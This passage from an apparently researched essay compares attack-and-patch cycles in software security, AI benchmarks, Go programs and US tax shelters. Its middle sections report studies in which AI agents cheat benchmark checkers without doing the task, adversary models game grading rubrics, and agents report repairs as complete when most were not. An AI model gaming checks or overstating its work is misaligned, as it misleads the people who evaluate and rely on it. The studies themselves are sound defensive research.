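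The study's main weakness is that nobody recorded how hard people were looking for flaws, and reports would also fall if researchers lost interest in old code. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), had earlier reached the opposite result, that the data couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. Ozment and Schechter had better information about when each flaw entered the code, but they had also picked a system in which patching was especially likely to work. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 vulnerabilities from Firefox. Known vulnerabilities per line of code generally fell in both as developers patched old flaws, but they kept adding new ones, and newly written code was not reliably safer than old code.

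In 2026 AI models greatly increased the speed of the search. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, including one in OpenBSD that was 27 years old. It must have entered the code around 1999, early in the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that version 150 of Firefox contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with the same model. Version 148 had contained 22 fixes from a search with an older Anthropic model. A falling rate of discovery is therefore weak evidence that few flaws remain, because it may only mean that the current searchers have found most of what they can.

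Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said that the defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen so far, which suggests that the model was finding familiar kinds of bugs faster rather than discovering a new kind. But Firefox keeps gaining new code, and attackers will get capable models too. Holley could still be right if defenders can search each batch of new code thoroughly before they release it, since new releases would then stop adding bugs for attackers to find.

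### Learning from counterexamples

A defender who learns a general rule from each loophole can finish much sooner than one who only keeps a list of loopholes. Suppose an official decides which financial deals to block. Each deal is described by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether it involves a foreign company or lasts less than a year, so there are 1,024 possible deals. The official believes that certain features are signs of abuse and that the right rule blocks every deal with at least one of them. Since each feature either is or isn't a sign of abuse, there are also 1,024 candidate rules.

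The official applies every remaining candidate rule to each new deal and follows the majority. If the decision proves wrong, at least half of the candidates were wrong, and the official discards them. At most 512 remain after one mistake, 256 after two, and a single rule after ten. The official therefore makes at most ten mistakes, counting both missed loopholes and false positives. A list can take far longer. If a foreign company's involvement is the only sign of abuse, 512 of the possible deals are abusive, and a planner can use each one once before it goes on the list.

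This guarantee holds even against a planner who knows the official's method and presents the deals in the worst possible order. Doubling the number of candidate rules adds only one possible mistake, so with about a million candidates, the official would make at most 20 mistakes.

But if the official considers every possible way of dividing the 1,024 deals into allowed and forbidden ones, there are 2^1,024 candidates, and the guaranteed maximum rises to 1,024 mistakes, one for each deal. With nothing ruled out in advance, the official learns nothing about one deal from another and has to go back to listing them one by one.

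The right rule must therefore be in a limited set of candidates, and this assumption is the most likely to fail. Suppose that a deal is abusive only if it both involves a foreign company and lasts less than a year. The official sees a harmless deal whose only feature is the foreign company, and strikes out every rule that treats foreign companies as a sign of abuse. After a harmless deal whose only feature is its short length, the official also strikes out the rules that treat short deals as a sign. Then a deal with just these two features turns out to be abusive, which rules out the remaining candidates, so all 1,024 rules have been eliminated after three cases.

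A planner can also add an eleventh feature that none of the rules mentions. Tax planners do something like this when they defeat the delta test with a clause that ends the investment at a set price. The official can respond by adding rules that cover the new feature, but each addition allows more mistakes. If planners never run out of features, the mistakes may never end.

The official must also find out which decisions were wrong. A tax authority that audits few returns misses many of its mistakes, and so does an AI developer who never learns what a user did with an answer.

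### When both sides choose their best reply

Neither of these models lets both sides plan against each other. Game theorists study that situation with the double oracle method, which solves games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Each side starts with only a few of its options. The method computes each side's best plan from those options, which may be a mixture, such as choosing each of two options half the time. It then searches the whole game for each side's best reply to the other's plan and adds any reply that does better than the options already included. These steps repeat until neither side has a better reply to add.

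Suppose a smuggler can use two roads and a patrol can watch only one at a time. At first both consider only the north road, and the patrol catches the smuggler. The smuggler's best reply is to switch to the south road, and the patrol's best reply is to start watching that road too. Once both sides consider both roads, the best plan for each is to choose one at random, and neither can improve on it. The moves and countermoves have ended, but half of the smuggler's loads still get through. The process has therefore not converged, because convergence also requires the harm to become small. Closing one road for good would reduce the harm, because the patrol could then watch the other all the time.

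The patrol also has to keep its old options. If each side replied only to the other's latest move, the patrol would follow the smuggler from one road to the other forever. An AI developer who retrains a model against a new jailbreak should therefore check that earlier jailbreaks still fail.

If the number of options is finite, the method must end, because every round except the last adds at least one new option. The final plans are then the best available in the whole game, but the method may have to go through all the options first. Suppose each side picks a level of sophistication from 1 to 100. A side exactly one level ahead wins a point from the other, and a side further ahead wins half a point. If both start at level 1, the best reply is level 2, then level 3, and so on up to 100, where they tie. A player who saw the whole game at the start would go straight to level 100.

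Zhang and Sandholm (2024) prove in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that the number of rounds the double oracle method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the game. For games in which the players see only part of a changing situation, this is true however the method chooses between equally good options. For games that consist of a tree of possible moves, the proof assumes that those choices go as badly as possible. These are worst cases, and the method is popular because it often does well in practice. But they show that a finite number of options does not by itself guarantee that patching will end within a practical amount of time. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible prompts of 100 words, which is far too many for a developer to wait for attackers to run out.

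In tax and sanctions, the assumption most likely to fail is that the players' options stay the same. A new type of contract or a new shipping company gives the evader a move that didn't exist when the defender worked out its response. The gains and losses also don't balance exactly, since money that a taxpayer spends on avoidance doesn't go to the government.

The table lists the conditions that matter in these models and adds the role of frictions. If a condition in the right-hand column holds, patching may never end, and the cycle escalates if both sides also keep raising their effort.

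| Condition | Favours convergence | Favours escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of loopholes | Fixed, or defenders clear new ones before evaders can reach them | New contracts, ships or model abilities keep adding more |
| Side effects of patches | A patch rarely creates a new loophole | Each patch creates one or more on average |
| Knowledge of evasions | The defender sees each one and patches at once | Evaders keep them secret, or repairs come late |
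| Search effort | The defender covers most of the stock first | Evaders need only one loophole among very many |
| Links between loopholes | One repair removes a whole class | One success leads evaders to many others |
| Learning from each case | The right rule is among a limited set of candidates | Evaders keep adding features that no candidate covers |
| Range of moves | Small, and old defences stay in force | Vast or growing, or the defender answers only the latest move |
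| Cost of the next variant | Higher than the gain, because of frictions | Close to zero |

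## Experiments with repeated attack and repair

Formal models show which conditions would let patching end, but not how often those conditions hold. Experiments give a partial answer. Researchers let an attacker and a defender take turns, record the resources each side uses, and test the final defence. Both sides are usually AI programs, so many rounds fit into a few days or months. The experiments leave out most frictions, such as legal fees and the fear of punishment.

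### Nine rounds of Go

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and try to surround territory and each other's stones. The best programs play far better than any human. Researchers trained a simple attacking program that won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, but lost to human amateurs. The attacker made KataGo misjudge a ring-shaped group of stones, so the researchers called this the "cyclic attack". Go should favour the defender, because an attacker can choose only among legal moves and novices easily learn to avoid the trap.

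KataGo's developer began patching in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the patched program held up well against the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 47% of games against a version from May 2023, and another won 65% against a version from December 2023. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the newest attacks. Another attacker then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was now doing 16 times as much search before each move.

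Tseng and colleagues also ran a longer cycle of their own. In each round, the defender trained until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender. After nine rounds, the defender lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier attackers. The researchers then trained a new attacker that had never played against the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender. The new attacker won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, eight times as many as KataGo needs to outplay humans.

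The fresh attacker began as a program that didn't use the cyclic attack, but training still led it to a new form of that attack. Most of the reliable attacks in the study were variants of this class. People find the differences between the variants subtle and can defend against all of them about equally well, but KataGo had to learn to defend against each one almost separately. One attack outside this class got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, and it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version.

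After nine rounds, the defence worked well against an attack that used little computing, if the defender had time to search, but was much weaker against one that used more. When the defender searched 4,096 positions per move, the fresh attacker won only 4% of games, while the original attack had won 97% against the unpatched program at that setting. The last attacker from the loop, which trained for longer and used 26% of the defender's computing, still won 42% of games when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move.

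Finding attacks within the loop took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to produce many different training attacks with less computing. They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, in case the old type was the root of the problem. The new program played at a professional level but still lost 78% of its games to a retrained cyclic attacker, which suggests that the old type was not the cause.

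### Repairing a checker with three agents

Later experiments replace Go programs with agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Developers measure agents with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks scored by an automatic checker. An agent can sometimes satisfy the checker without doing the task. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models, given only the task description, could cheat in this way on 323 of the 1,968 tasks examined (16%).

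A loop with three agents repairs the checkers. A "hacker" gets up to three attempts per round to pass the checker without solving the task. If it succeeds, a "fixer" changes the checker to block that exploit. Then a "solver" tries to do the task without an exploit, and the loop keeps the patch only if the solver passes. The loop stops when the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

Zhong and colleagues tested the loop on KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics chips. They collected 15 cheating strategies from public reports and had a stronger model than the one in the loop carry them out. Their success rate fell from 62% to 0% by the eighth round and stayed there. The researchers scored this on a single task because all the KernelBench tasks they used share one checker.

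Terminal Bench has more varied command-line tasks, each of which needs its own tests. Across 77 tasks, the success rate of documented exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. The success rate of attacks by a stronger model without hints fell further, from 39% to 17%. Zhong and colleagues note that the documented exploits came from human researchers and required creative leaps that agents currently miss, so a loop that uses an AI hacker to find exploits defends better against AI hackers than against human ones.

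The KernelBench run also showed, by accident, why the third agent, the solver, matters. To save computing, Zhong and colleagues replaced it with one fixed reference solution, which never used the standard method for submitting custom code that most honest solutions rely on. The fixer blocked that method along with the exploits, and nothing in the loop caught the mistake. The final checker stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution in the test. In one late round a fixer noticed the fault and corrected it, but the next update, copied from patches for other tasks, brought it back. The researchers then had the overly strict defences relaxed, after which the checker accepted between 92% and 98% of honest solutions and the attack rate stayed at zero.

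Terminal Bench had a real solver throughout, but the checkers still became stricter, and the share of honest attempts they accepted fell from 76% to 65%. One solver attempt per patch can show that some honest solution still works, but not that all of them do.

Attackers can help to prevent this kind of damage too. In Huang, Liu and colleagues' *RvB* (2026), one agent attacked a pharmacy management program with ten known flaws and another repaired it. After five rounds, the repairs stopped the attacks on 90% of the flaws without ever breaking the service. When agents cooperated with no attacker, up to 60% of cases ended with a broken service. The attacker's reports showed exactly where the problem was, so the defender had less reason to delete things at random. This was a small test, though, and the same method worked less well for a jailbreak filter, which stopped 45% of the newest attacks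 after four rounds.

### An attacker who can read the patch

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst result for defenders. It used five software environments whose flaws had no published fix, so that the agents couldn't look up the answer. The attacker and defender worked in continuing sessions, in which the attacker could read each patch and the defender could see the attacker's exploits. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender moved first and changed the source code.

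That figure overstates how often an attacker got round a working patch, because the attacker also won if the repair failed to build or broke a legitimate function. The researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail. In a separate part of the study, seven AI systems tried to repair the same five environments. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average score was zero in two environments and 0.08 in a third. Those three environments account for 47 of the 117 rounds, and many of the attacker's wins in them probably came from repairs that never worked. In one of the reviewed rounds, the attacker did get round a working patch. A test confirmed that the patch had stopped the original exploit, the attacker read the patch, and a later attack succeeded.

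A second measurement is more relevant to the question of near variants. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 intervals in which the defender had stopped the original exploit and the software did not change between tests. In 92 of them, or 18%, at least one other exploit worked. Some of these intervals fell midway through a repair, and many came from the same sessions, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

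Defenders also overestimated their own work. Of 12 repairs in these environments that an agent had reported as complete, 9 received less than full marks. A defender who wrongly thinks a loophole is closed has no reason to keep working on it.

*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how often a patch that stops one exploit fails to stop another. For each of 101 publicly known flaws in real software, one agent wrote an exploit and a second patched the program until the exploit failed. The first agent then attacked the patched program, looking for a different exploit of the same flaw, and succeeded in 41% of runs. The researchers didn't check by machine that each new exploit was different in substance, so they treat 41% as an upper limit on how often the agent found a truly different one.

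Each new exploit became a permanent requirement for later patches, and the attacker could try again for up to four rounds.

| Round | Patched programs attacked | New exploit found | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 41 | 41% |
| 2 | 41 | 15 | 37% |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 50% |

The number of programs that still yield a new exploit falls from 41 to 4. The success rate doesn't fall, but only programs that have just yielded an exploit go on to the next round, so the later groups probably contain the programs with the most weaknesses. For most flaws the search ended within the budget, but for a few it showed no sign of ending.

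Iranmanesh and colleagues then tested the final patches with handwritten exploits that neither agent had seen. Of the exploits that the software's official fix blocks, a single repair attempt with no attacker stopped 78.1% on average, and the full process stopped 84.7%. Of the exploits that still work after the official fix, the single attempt stopped 42.1% and the full process stopped 62.5%. The rounds of attack never lowered a patch's score. The full process cost $2.09 per flaw, compared with $0.45 for a single attempt.

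Human programmers leave the same gaps. In 2016 the developers of a widely used Java library fixed a flaw in the way it unpacked archives. The fix stopped the reported attack but missed a close variant, which they blocked only in 2025. Someone who spent an hour attacking the first fix might have found the variant in 2016.

### When new exploits gain less

Counting successful exploits can hide progress, because an exploit may still work but gain almost nothing. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which one language model writes medical questions to train another. The first model also writes a rubric for each question, listing the points an answer should make and the errors it should avoid. A model in training soon learns to name the expected topics without saying anything useful about them.

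An adversary model therefore tests each rubric before training starts. Given the rubric, it writes an answer meant to score as high as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the useless answer outscores the honest one or comes close, the system rewrites the rubric with criteria that favour the honest one. For example, it might replace a criterion that rewards mentioning the danger of a dislocated collarbone with one that rewards stating how often the bone presses on structures in the chest.

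Repairs continued during training, and the adversary attacked each patched rubric again. It found a new exploit in 247 of 293 first-round cases (84%), so by that count the patches hardly worked. The rewrites before training look much better by average score. They cut the useless answer's lead over the honest one from 0.43 to 0.01, on a scale where full marks are 1, though useless answers still scored well enough to count as exploits on nearly four-fifths of the repaired rubrics.

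Part of that improvement was built into the method, because the system adopted a rewrite only if a new attack on it had a smaller lead than before, so the average lead was bound to fall. A test outside the loop, on 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians, gives better evidence. The model trained with the adversary's rounds of attack and repair scored 0.533, compared with 0.506 without them. This modest gain suggests that the model learned more from the repairs than how to satisfy new rubrics.

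### Tax schemes against audit rules

Researchers at MIT have simulated a patch cycle in tax. In *Detecting tax evasion*, Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016) use co-evolution, a method in which two populations, here tax schemes and audit policies, change in response to each other. They aim to predict which schemes are likely to appear after a change in audit policy, so that a tax authority can prepare for them.

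When Hemberg and colleagues tried the method on a known scheme called iBOB, the two sides oscillated, as competing species often do in nature. The same thing happens when a patrol follows a smuggler from one road to the other. A software project can avoid this with little effort by keeping every old exploit as a test, as P2Patch does. An audit office has a harder choice, because checking for old schemes takes staff time away from new ones.

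The simulation is weak evidence about how real tax cycles end. Its planners don't pay legal fees or take business risks unless the programmer includes them, and they can only build schemes from the kinds of transaction the program represents. The simulation is more useful for its original purpose of finding near variants of a known scheme before real planners do.

### Why some loops closed

KernelBench is the clearest case of a patch cycle that ended, at least for the attacks tested. Comparing it with the other cases suggests why.

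| Experiment | What the defender repaired | Could the final attacker inspect the defence? | Result at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go (Tseng and colleagues) | One neural network | It could query the network | Fresh attacker won 81% or 4% of games, depending on search |
| KernelBench (Zhong and colleagues) | One shared checker | No | 0% of attacks succeeded |
| Terminal Bench (Zhong and colleagues) | Checkers for 77 varied tasks | No | 39% succeeded with hints, 17% without |
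| Unpublished flaws (Heldt and colleagues) | Five separate environments | Yes, it read each patch | Attacker won 115 of 117 rounds |
| Rubrics (Dai and colleagues) | A separate rubric for each question | Yes, it saw the rubric | New exploit in 247 of 293 cases |

Shared structure helped a great deal on KernelBench, where the fixers put their patches in a common pool. The final checker for the first task contained defences from 13 other tasks and none from its own. When Zhong and colleagues ran the loop without the pool and without letting the hacker read the checker, 52% of documented exploits still worked. Adding only the pool reduced this to 6%. On Terminal Bench, the fixers could share only the parts that the tests had in common. No patch could fix some of its tasks, because the checker could not detect whether the agent had done the work. Those tasks need a structural fix, which means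 a new test environment where the checker can detect this.

But the attacks in Go had shared structure too. Nearly all of them exploited the same weakness in KataGo, and nine rounds didn't remove it. The defenders probably differed in how they could use what the attacks had in common. A programmer can write a rule that separates the code under test from the code that tests it, which blocks a whole class of exploits at once. KataGo could learn only from examples, and it didn't learn the general rule that people pick up quickly.

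Even on KernelBench, it made a large difference whether attackers could see the defence. Outside attackers, who couldn't read the checker, had stopped succeeding by round 8. The hacker inside the loop could read it, and was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. Tax planners and sanctioned traders can usually see the defence too, because statutes and sanctions lists are public. Jailbreakers are somewhere in between, since they can't read a developer's filters but can test them with as many prompts as their accounts allow.

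Hiding a defence can also make up for a weaker defender. The model that wrote the patches in the KernelBench loop was less capable than the two models that later attacked the checker, but its patches still held. Zhong and colleagues think this is because the weaker model could read the code, unlike the attackers. That is encouraging for developers preparing for next year's models, although a more capable attacker that could also see the checker would be a much harder test.

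Who attacks last matters most. After nine rounds, the Go defender had beaten every earlier attacker and would have looked nearly safe if testing had stopped there, but new attackers showed how vulnerable it still was. The zero on KernelBench hasn't passed a test of that kind. Zhong and colleagues had their final attackers write a set of programs once and scored the same programs against every version of the checker, so no attacker could adapt to the finished one. The result is strong evidence that the loop blocked the known exploits and many that a capable model would try first, but much weaker evidence about an optimizer that can submit a program, see it fail, and try again.

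## Tax shelters: named transactions and broader rules

Tax planners also learn from failed attempts, but a scheme may run for more than ten years before a court decides whether it works. The US Congress and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) have been responding to such schemes for fifty years, with measures ranging from lists of named deals to tests of a taxpayer's purpose.

A tax shelter is an arrangement that people enter mainly for the tax it saves. Some shelters create a loss that exists only on paper. In one called Son of BOSS, an investor might buy an option for $1,000,000 and sell a nearly identical one for $990,000, at a net cost of $10,000. The investor puts both into a partnership and claims to have paid $1,000,000 for the partnership stake, counting the option bought but not the obligation from the option sold. The stake is really worth about $10,000, so the investor sells it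 for that price and reports a loss of $990,000. At a tax rate of 40%, deducting this loss from other income saves $396,000.

Other shelters turn highly taxed income into lightly taxed income. Suppose investors make $1 million from rapid trading, taxed at 35%. They owe $350,000 that year. If they can present the profit as the gain on a single long-lived contract, the rate falls to 15%, and they owe $150,000 when the contract ends. If that is ten years away and their money earns 5% a year, setting aside about $92,000 now will cover the bill.

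### Limits on losses, 1976 to 1986

Many shelters of the 1970s relied on loans for which the investor was not personally liable. An investor might put $20,000 into a film and borrow another $80,000 for it. If the film flopped, the lender could claim only the film, and the investor deducted a loss of $100,000. At a 50% rate this saved $50,000 in tax, although some tax might fall due years later when the lender wrote off the loan. The at-risk rules of 1976 limited the deduction to the amount the investor could lose, here $20,000, so the saving fell to $10,000.

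The principle was general, but Congress first applied it to four named activities: films, farming, equipment leasing, and oil and gas exploration. Two years later it extended the limit to most other activities but left out real estate, which became a mainstay of the shelter business in the early 1980s. Congress brought real estate under the rules only in 1986, with an exception for many ordinary property loans.

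The passive-loss rules of 1986 went further by letting people deduct losses from a business they didn't help run only against income from other such businesses. A dentist with a $100,000 loss from a cattle partnership could no longer deduct it from patient fees, and had to carry it forward until the dentist had passive income or sold the stake. Switching from cattle to films no longer helped, because the rules depended on the investor's role, not the type of asset. For most people who earned salaries or professional fees, the rules removed the immediate tax saving that this type of shelter relied on.

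The mass market in these shelters collapsed after 1986, but the passive-loss rules were only part of the reason. The same law cut the top rate from 50% to 28%, so a paper loss of $100,000 that once saved $50,000 now saved at most $28,000. It also made shelters less attractive by repealing a generous credit for buying equipment and slowing write-offs for buildings. Promoters partly got around the passive-loss rules by selling investments designed to produce passive income, which could absorb the losses people already had. But those investments had to make a real profit, which is harder to arrange than a paper loss.

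The passive-loss rules didn't apply to most large companies, and companies were the main buyers of the next generation of shelters in the 1990s. In one type, a company bought foreign shares just before a dividend, collected it, and sold the shares almost immediately. It then claimed an American tax credit for the foreign tax withheld from the dividend. Congress responded by requiring a minimum holding period. According to the tax law professor Reuven Avi-Yonah, taxpayers then moved on to similar deals involving interest and royalties, and Congress had to pass a second provision to cover those. He concludes that legislators can't foresee even a substitution this simple.

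Old rules can also create loopholes. The accounting firm KPMG built a shelter around a provision on when a company's purchase of its own shares counts as a dividend. By then, changes in tax rates and share ownership meant the provision served almost no purpose, and Avi-Yonah thinks repealing it would have made the shelter impossible. Legislators seldom repeal such provisions. By his count, the tax code now has over a million words and the regulations another four million.

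### A public list of shelters

In February 2000 the IRS began to publish a list of named shelters, called "listed transactions". Anyone who takes part in a listed transaction, or one "substantially similar" to it, must report it on a special form. The advisers who arrange such deals must also report them and keep lists of their clients. Taxpayers who fail to report a listed transaction face heavy penalties, which Congress added in 2004 (McGovern and Brewer 2024, *Guest Blog*). The IRS also has until at least a year after it receives the missing information to assess the tax.

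Once a transaction is listed, the IRS knows where to look and customers know that an audit is likely, but listing doesn't by itself cancel anyone's deduction. It helps meet one of the conditions for convergence, since secret loopholes stay open longest.

The IRS's *Listed transactions in chronological order* includes several schemes that are close variants of one another. A 1999 notice described BOSS, in which investors used distributions of mortgaged or otherwise encumbered property to claim losses on money they had already got back. By August 2000 the IRS was listing Son of BOSS, which reached a similar result with inflated partnership stakes. The list also contains "lease-in, lease-out", in which a taxpayer leased property and immediately leased it back to the owner. In 2005 the IRS added "sale-in, lease-out", in which the taxpayer bought the property instead of leasing it, then leased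 it back.

The words "substantially similar" sometimes let the IRS extend an existing listing to new versions of a scheme. In June 2002 it listed a scheme that used a pair of offsetting bets inside a partnership to claim a loss while leaving the matching gain with someone else. Planners kept the pair of bets but changed the legal structure, using an S corporation (a small family-type company) in one version and a bank's common trust fund in another. The IRS declared the first version substantially similar later in 2002 and the second in 2003.

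The IRS named 28 of the first 34 transactions on the list between February 2000 and April 2004, and took until the end of 2016 to name the other six. The slowdown could mean that promoters were running out of easy ideas, or that the IRS had become slower at spotting them. The IRS was slow with at least one scheme. Hedge funds used basket options throughout much of the 2000s, and the IRS didn't list them until 2015.

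### Basket options as a reply to Section 1260

Section 1260, the 1999 rule against contracts that mimic a hedge fund stake, applies only if the contract tracks a stake in certain kinds of entity, such as a partnership. A basket option tracks a portfolio in an account that a bank holds, so there is no partnership. Brennan and Schizer point out that Congress gave the Treasury power to extend the statute to other assets. Almost 25 years later, the Treasury had issued no regulations under it.

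The best-documented case is GWA, a firm that the hedge fund manager George Weiss set up to invest his and his colleagues' own money. It made ten such contracts with Deutsche Bank in the 2000s. In Brennan and Schizer's simplified account, GWA paid $10 for the right to buy a $100 portfolio for $90. The holder of an ordinary option can lose only the $10. But unless GWA paid in more money, this contract ended if the portfolio fell to $97, and the bank took the $3 loss out of GWA's $10. GWA therefore bore losses from the first dollar, much like an investor who had bought the shares with borrowed money.

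According to the facts in the U.S. Tax Court's *GWA, LLC v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), GWA also directed trades in the portfolio daily or hourly, using the same strategies it used elsewhere. Yet it claimed that the profits were not taxable until it exercised or ended an "option" with a term of at least 12 years. The contracts offered extra leverage as well. Until late 2006, anyone who bought American shares with borrowed money generally had to put up at least half their value, while GWA's contract gave it $100 of exposure for $10. A tax patch alone would not have removed that advantage.

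The IRS called similar contracts abusive in a 2010 memorandum. In 2014 Senate investigators estimated that Deutsche Bank had helped GWA and other funds avoid more than $3 billion in tax. The IRS listed the contracts the next year, but had to replace its first notices within months because their descriptions might have covered harmless deals. Another hedge fund firm, Renaissance Technologies, reportedly settled its own dispute for about $7 billion. GWA went to court in 2019, and the U.S. Tax Court ruled against it on these contracts in April 2025. The adjustments at issue exceeded $500 million of income for 2009 and 2010.

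The ruling relied on a principle much older than Section 1260. Regardless of how the contracts were labeled, the court found that they were not options and that GWA in substance owned the portfolio. A broad standard thus covered a scheme that the narrow patch had missed, although the decision came 15 years after the IRS's first warning.

Planners can still look for a close variant of the deal. One factor the court considered was who controlled the investments, and Brennan and Schizer note that a fund could write its strategy as an algorithm and hand it to the bank. The fund would then not need to direct each trade. The 2015 listing already covers taxpayers who design or choose such an algorithm, but listing only requires them to report the deal, and a court would still have to decide who owned the portfolio.

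### Testing whether two investments are alike

Any rule against imitation needs a test of similarity, and Brennan and Schizer's calculations show that delta can fail badly as that test. For example, a contract might give an investor five years to buy an asset for $70 when it is now worth $100. If the asset is fairly stable, the contract gains about 94 cents when the asset gains a dollar, so its delta is 0.94. A law that treats a delta above 0.90 as ownership would catch this contract.

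An added clause could make the right take effect only if the asset's price falls below $98 at some point in the five years. The chance of this is about 95% in their pricing model, so the investor gives up little, but delta drops to minus 1.52. When the price rises from $100 to $101, a fall below $98 becomes less likely, so the right is less likely to take effect and the contract loses value. Under this test, an investment that closely resembles ownership therefore looks like a bet against the asset.

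Brennan and Schizer's remedy has three steps. Lawmakers first decide how harmful the planning is and how many false positives they will accept to stop it. Then they use simple filters to exempt deals that are unlikely to be a problem, such as established commercial practices or transactions by people with modest incomes. Only the remaining deals go through an exact but expensive comparison. This spares most taxpayers from having to pay advisers to run it.

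The comparison measures the value of whatever the contract leaves out. An owner of the asset could lose the whole $100, but the investor with the right to buy for $70 loses nothing more if the price falls below $70. That protection is worth $1.31 in the example, or 1.31% of the asset's price. With the $98 clause, the difference rises to 9.22%. A law that treated any difference below 10% as ownership would catch both versions.

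This is much better than a measure that changes sign, but the clause still has some effect. With a limit of 5%, the plain contract would fail the test and the one with the clause would pass. Brennan and Schizer also discuss conditions with no commercial purpose, such as a coin toss that changes the purchase price halfway through. They suggest the law could ignore conditions that are almost certain to have one outcome, or repeat the comparison once the outcome is known. Repeating it is more accurate, but neither side knows the tax treatment until the outcome is known.

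### Conservation easements

A conservation easement is a permanent promise not to develop a piece of land. An owner who donates one to a charity may deduct the value the land has lost, which gives a farmer or a family a reason to preserve land they might otherwise sell. Promoters began marketing the deduction to investors. They bought land through a partnership, sold stakes in it, and hired an appraiser who put an enormous value on the houses or quarries that the easement ruled out.

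Fortune (2017) describes an abandoned golf course in South Carolina. Its owner couldn't sell it for $5.8 million in 2015 and cut the price to $5.4 million. The next year two promoters gathered investors who bought it at the market price, and an appraiser valued it at $41 million. The investors could claim $4 in deductions for every $1 they had put in. One of the promoters defended the valuation as legitimate.

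Someone who invested $100,000 on these terms and paid the top federal rate of the time, 39.6%, would deduct $400,000 and save $158,400 in tax. That is a profit of $58,400 even if the land never earns anything.

Deductions for all conservation easements rose from $971 million in 2012 to $3.2 billion in 2014, according to Giving Compass' *Estimating the rising cost of a surprising tax shelter*. In December 2016 the IRS listed syndicated easements, in which promoters sell stakes to investors, if the promised deduction was at least 2.5 times the investment. Figures that the IRS (2020) gave to the Senate Finance Committee show what happened after the listing.

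| Tax year | Deductions claimed | Partnerships that made donations | Different investors | Appraisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $6.0 billion | 249 | 12,000 | 23 |
| 2017 | $6.8 billion | 244 | 14,000 | 29 |
| 2018 | $9.2 billion | 296 | 16,900 | 34 |

Deductions rose by more than half in the two years after listing. Better reporting could explain part of the increase, since the figures come from the forms that listing requires. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Tax Deduction for Conservation Easement Contributions* also found that the number of taxpayers claiming easement deductions generally rose through 2018. Listing may have slowed the growth, but it didn't end the business.

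The likely penalties help to explain why. According to the IRS's *Conservation easements*, the Tax Court allows on average about 6% of the claimed deduction, with a 40% penalty for gross overvaluation. With that result, the investor with the $400,000 deduction saves only about $9,500 in tax and owes a penalty of nearly $60,000 on the unpaid tax. Including the original $100,000, the investor loses about $150,000, plus interest and legal fees. Since the possible profit is $58,400, the investment is still profitable on average if the chance of losing is below about 28%. Before there were many court rulings, many investors may have thought their chances were better than that.

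Congress eventually capped the deduction in December 2022. A partnership now loses the whole deduction if it claims more than 2.5 times its investors' basis in the property, which is roughly the money they have put in. The top federal rate is 37%, so the largest allowed deduction saves 92.5 cents for each dollar invested. An investor with no interest in the land therefore loses money unless state income tax brings the combined rate above 40%. The IRS can enforce the cap by comparing the deduction with the basis, without having to prove what the land is worth. Although the cap is a formula, it works as a structural fix for most investors because it removes the profit from buying a deduction.

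Congress took years to limit these deductions, partly because the industry opposed a limit. A 2019 bill contained one, but legislators dropped the measure from a funding package in 2020 and from a tax and social spending bill in 2021. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Readies Last-Ditch Effort to Limit Land Tax Deductions* reports that the industry spent more than $10 million on lobbying from 2017 and helped defeat earlier versions, sometimes at the last minute.

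The cap exempts land that a partnership has held for at least three years, most family partnerships, and easements on certified historic buildings. It also applies only to easements, so it doesn't cover a partnership that gives away the land itself. The company Valur markets such gifts in *Fee Simple Land Donations*, calling them the easement's "less popular cousin". According to Temple Law School's *IRS and Treasury Issue Final Syndicated Conservation Easement Regulations*, IRS rules of October 2024 treat a gift of the land as substantially similar if the deal otherwise meets the definition of a listed easement. Promoters and investors must report it, but the automatic cap still doesn't apply.

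In 2006 Congress tightened the rules for easements on the fronts of historic buildings, and the amounts deducted for them fell. Promoters later sold syndicated deals on historic properties too. In one, a partnership claimed a $22.6 million deduction for giving up the right to build above its property. The Tax Court allowed $900,000 and upheld a 40% penalty. *Tax Court Tears Down Deductions for Historic Structure Easements* (Berry 2026) covers another defeat for taxpayers in October 2026. Such rulings usually concern returns from years earlier, so they can't show whether the 2022 cap has pushed business towards historic buildings. A better test would compare deductions before and after the cap separately for easements, gifts of land and historic buildings.

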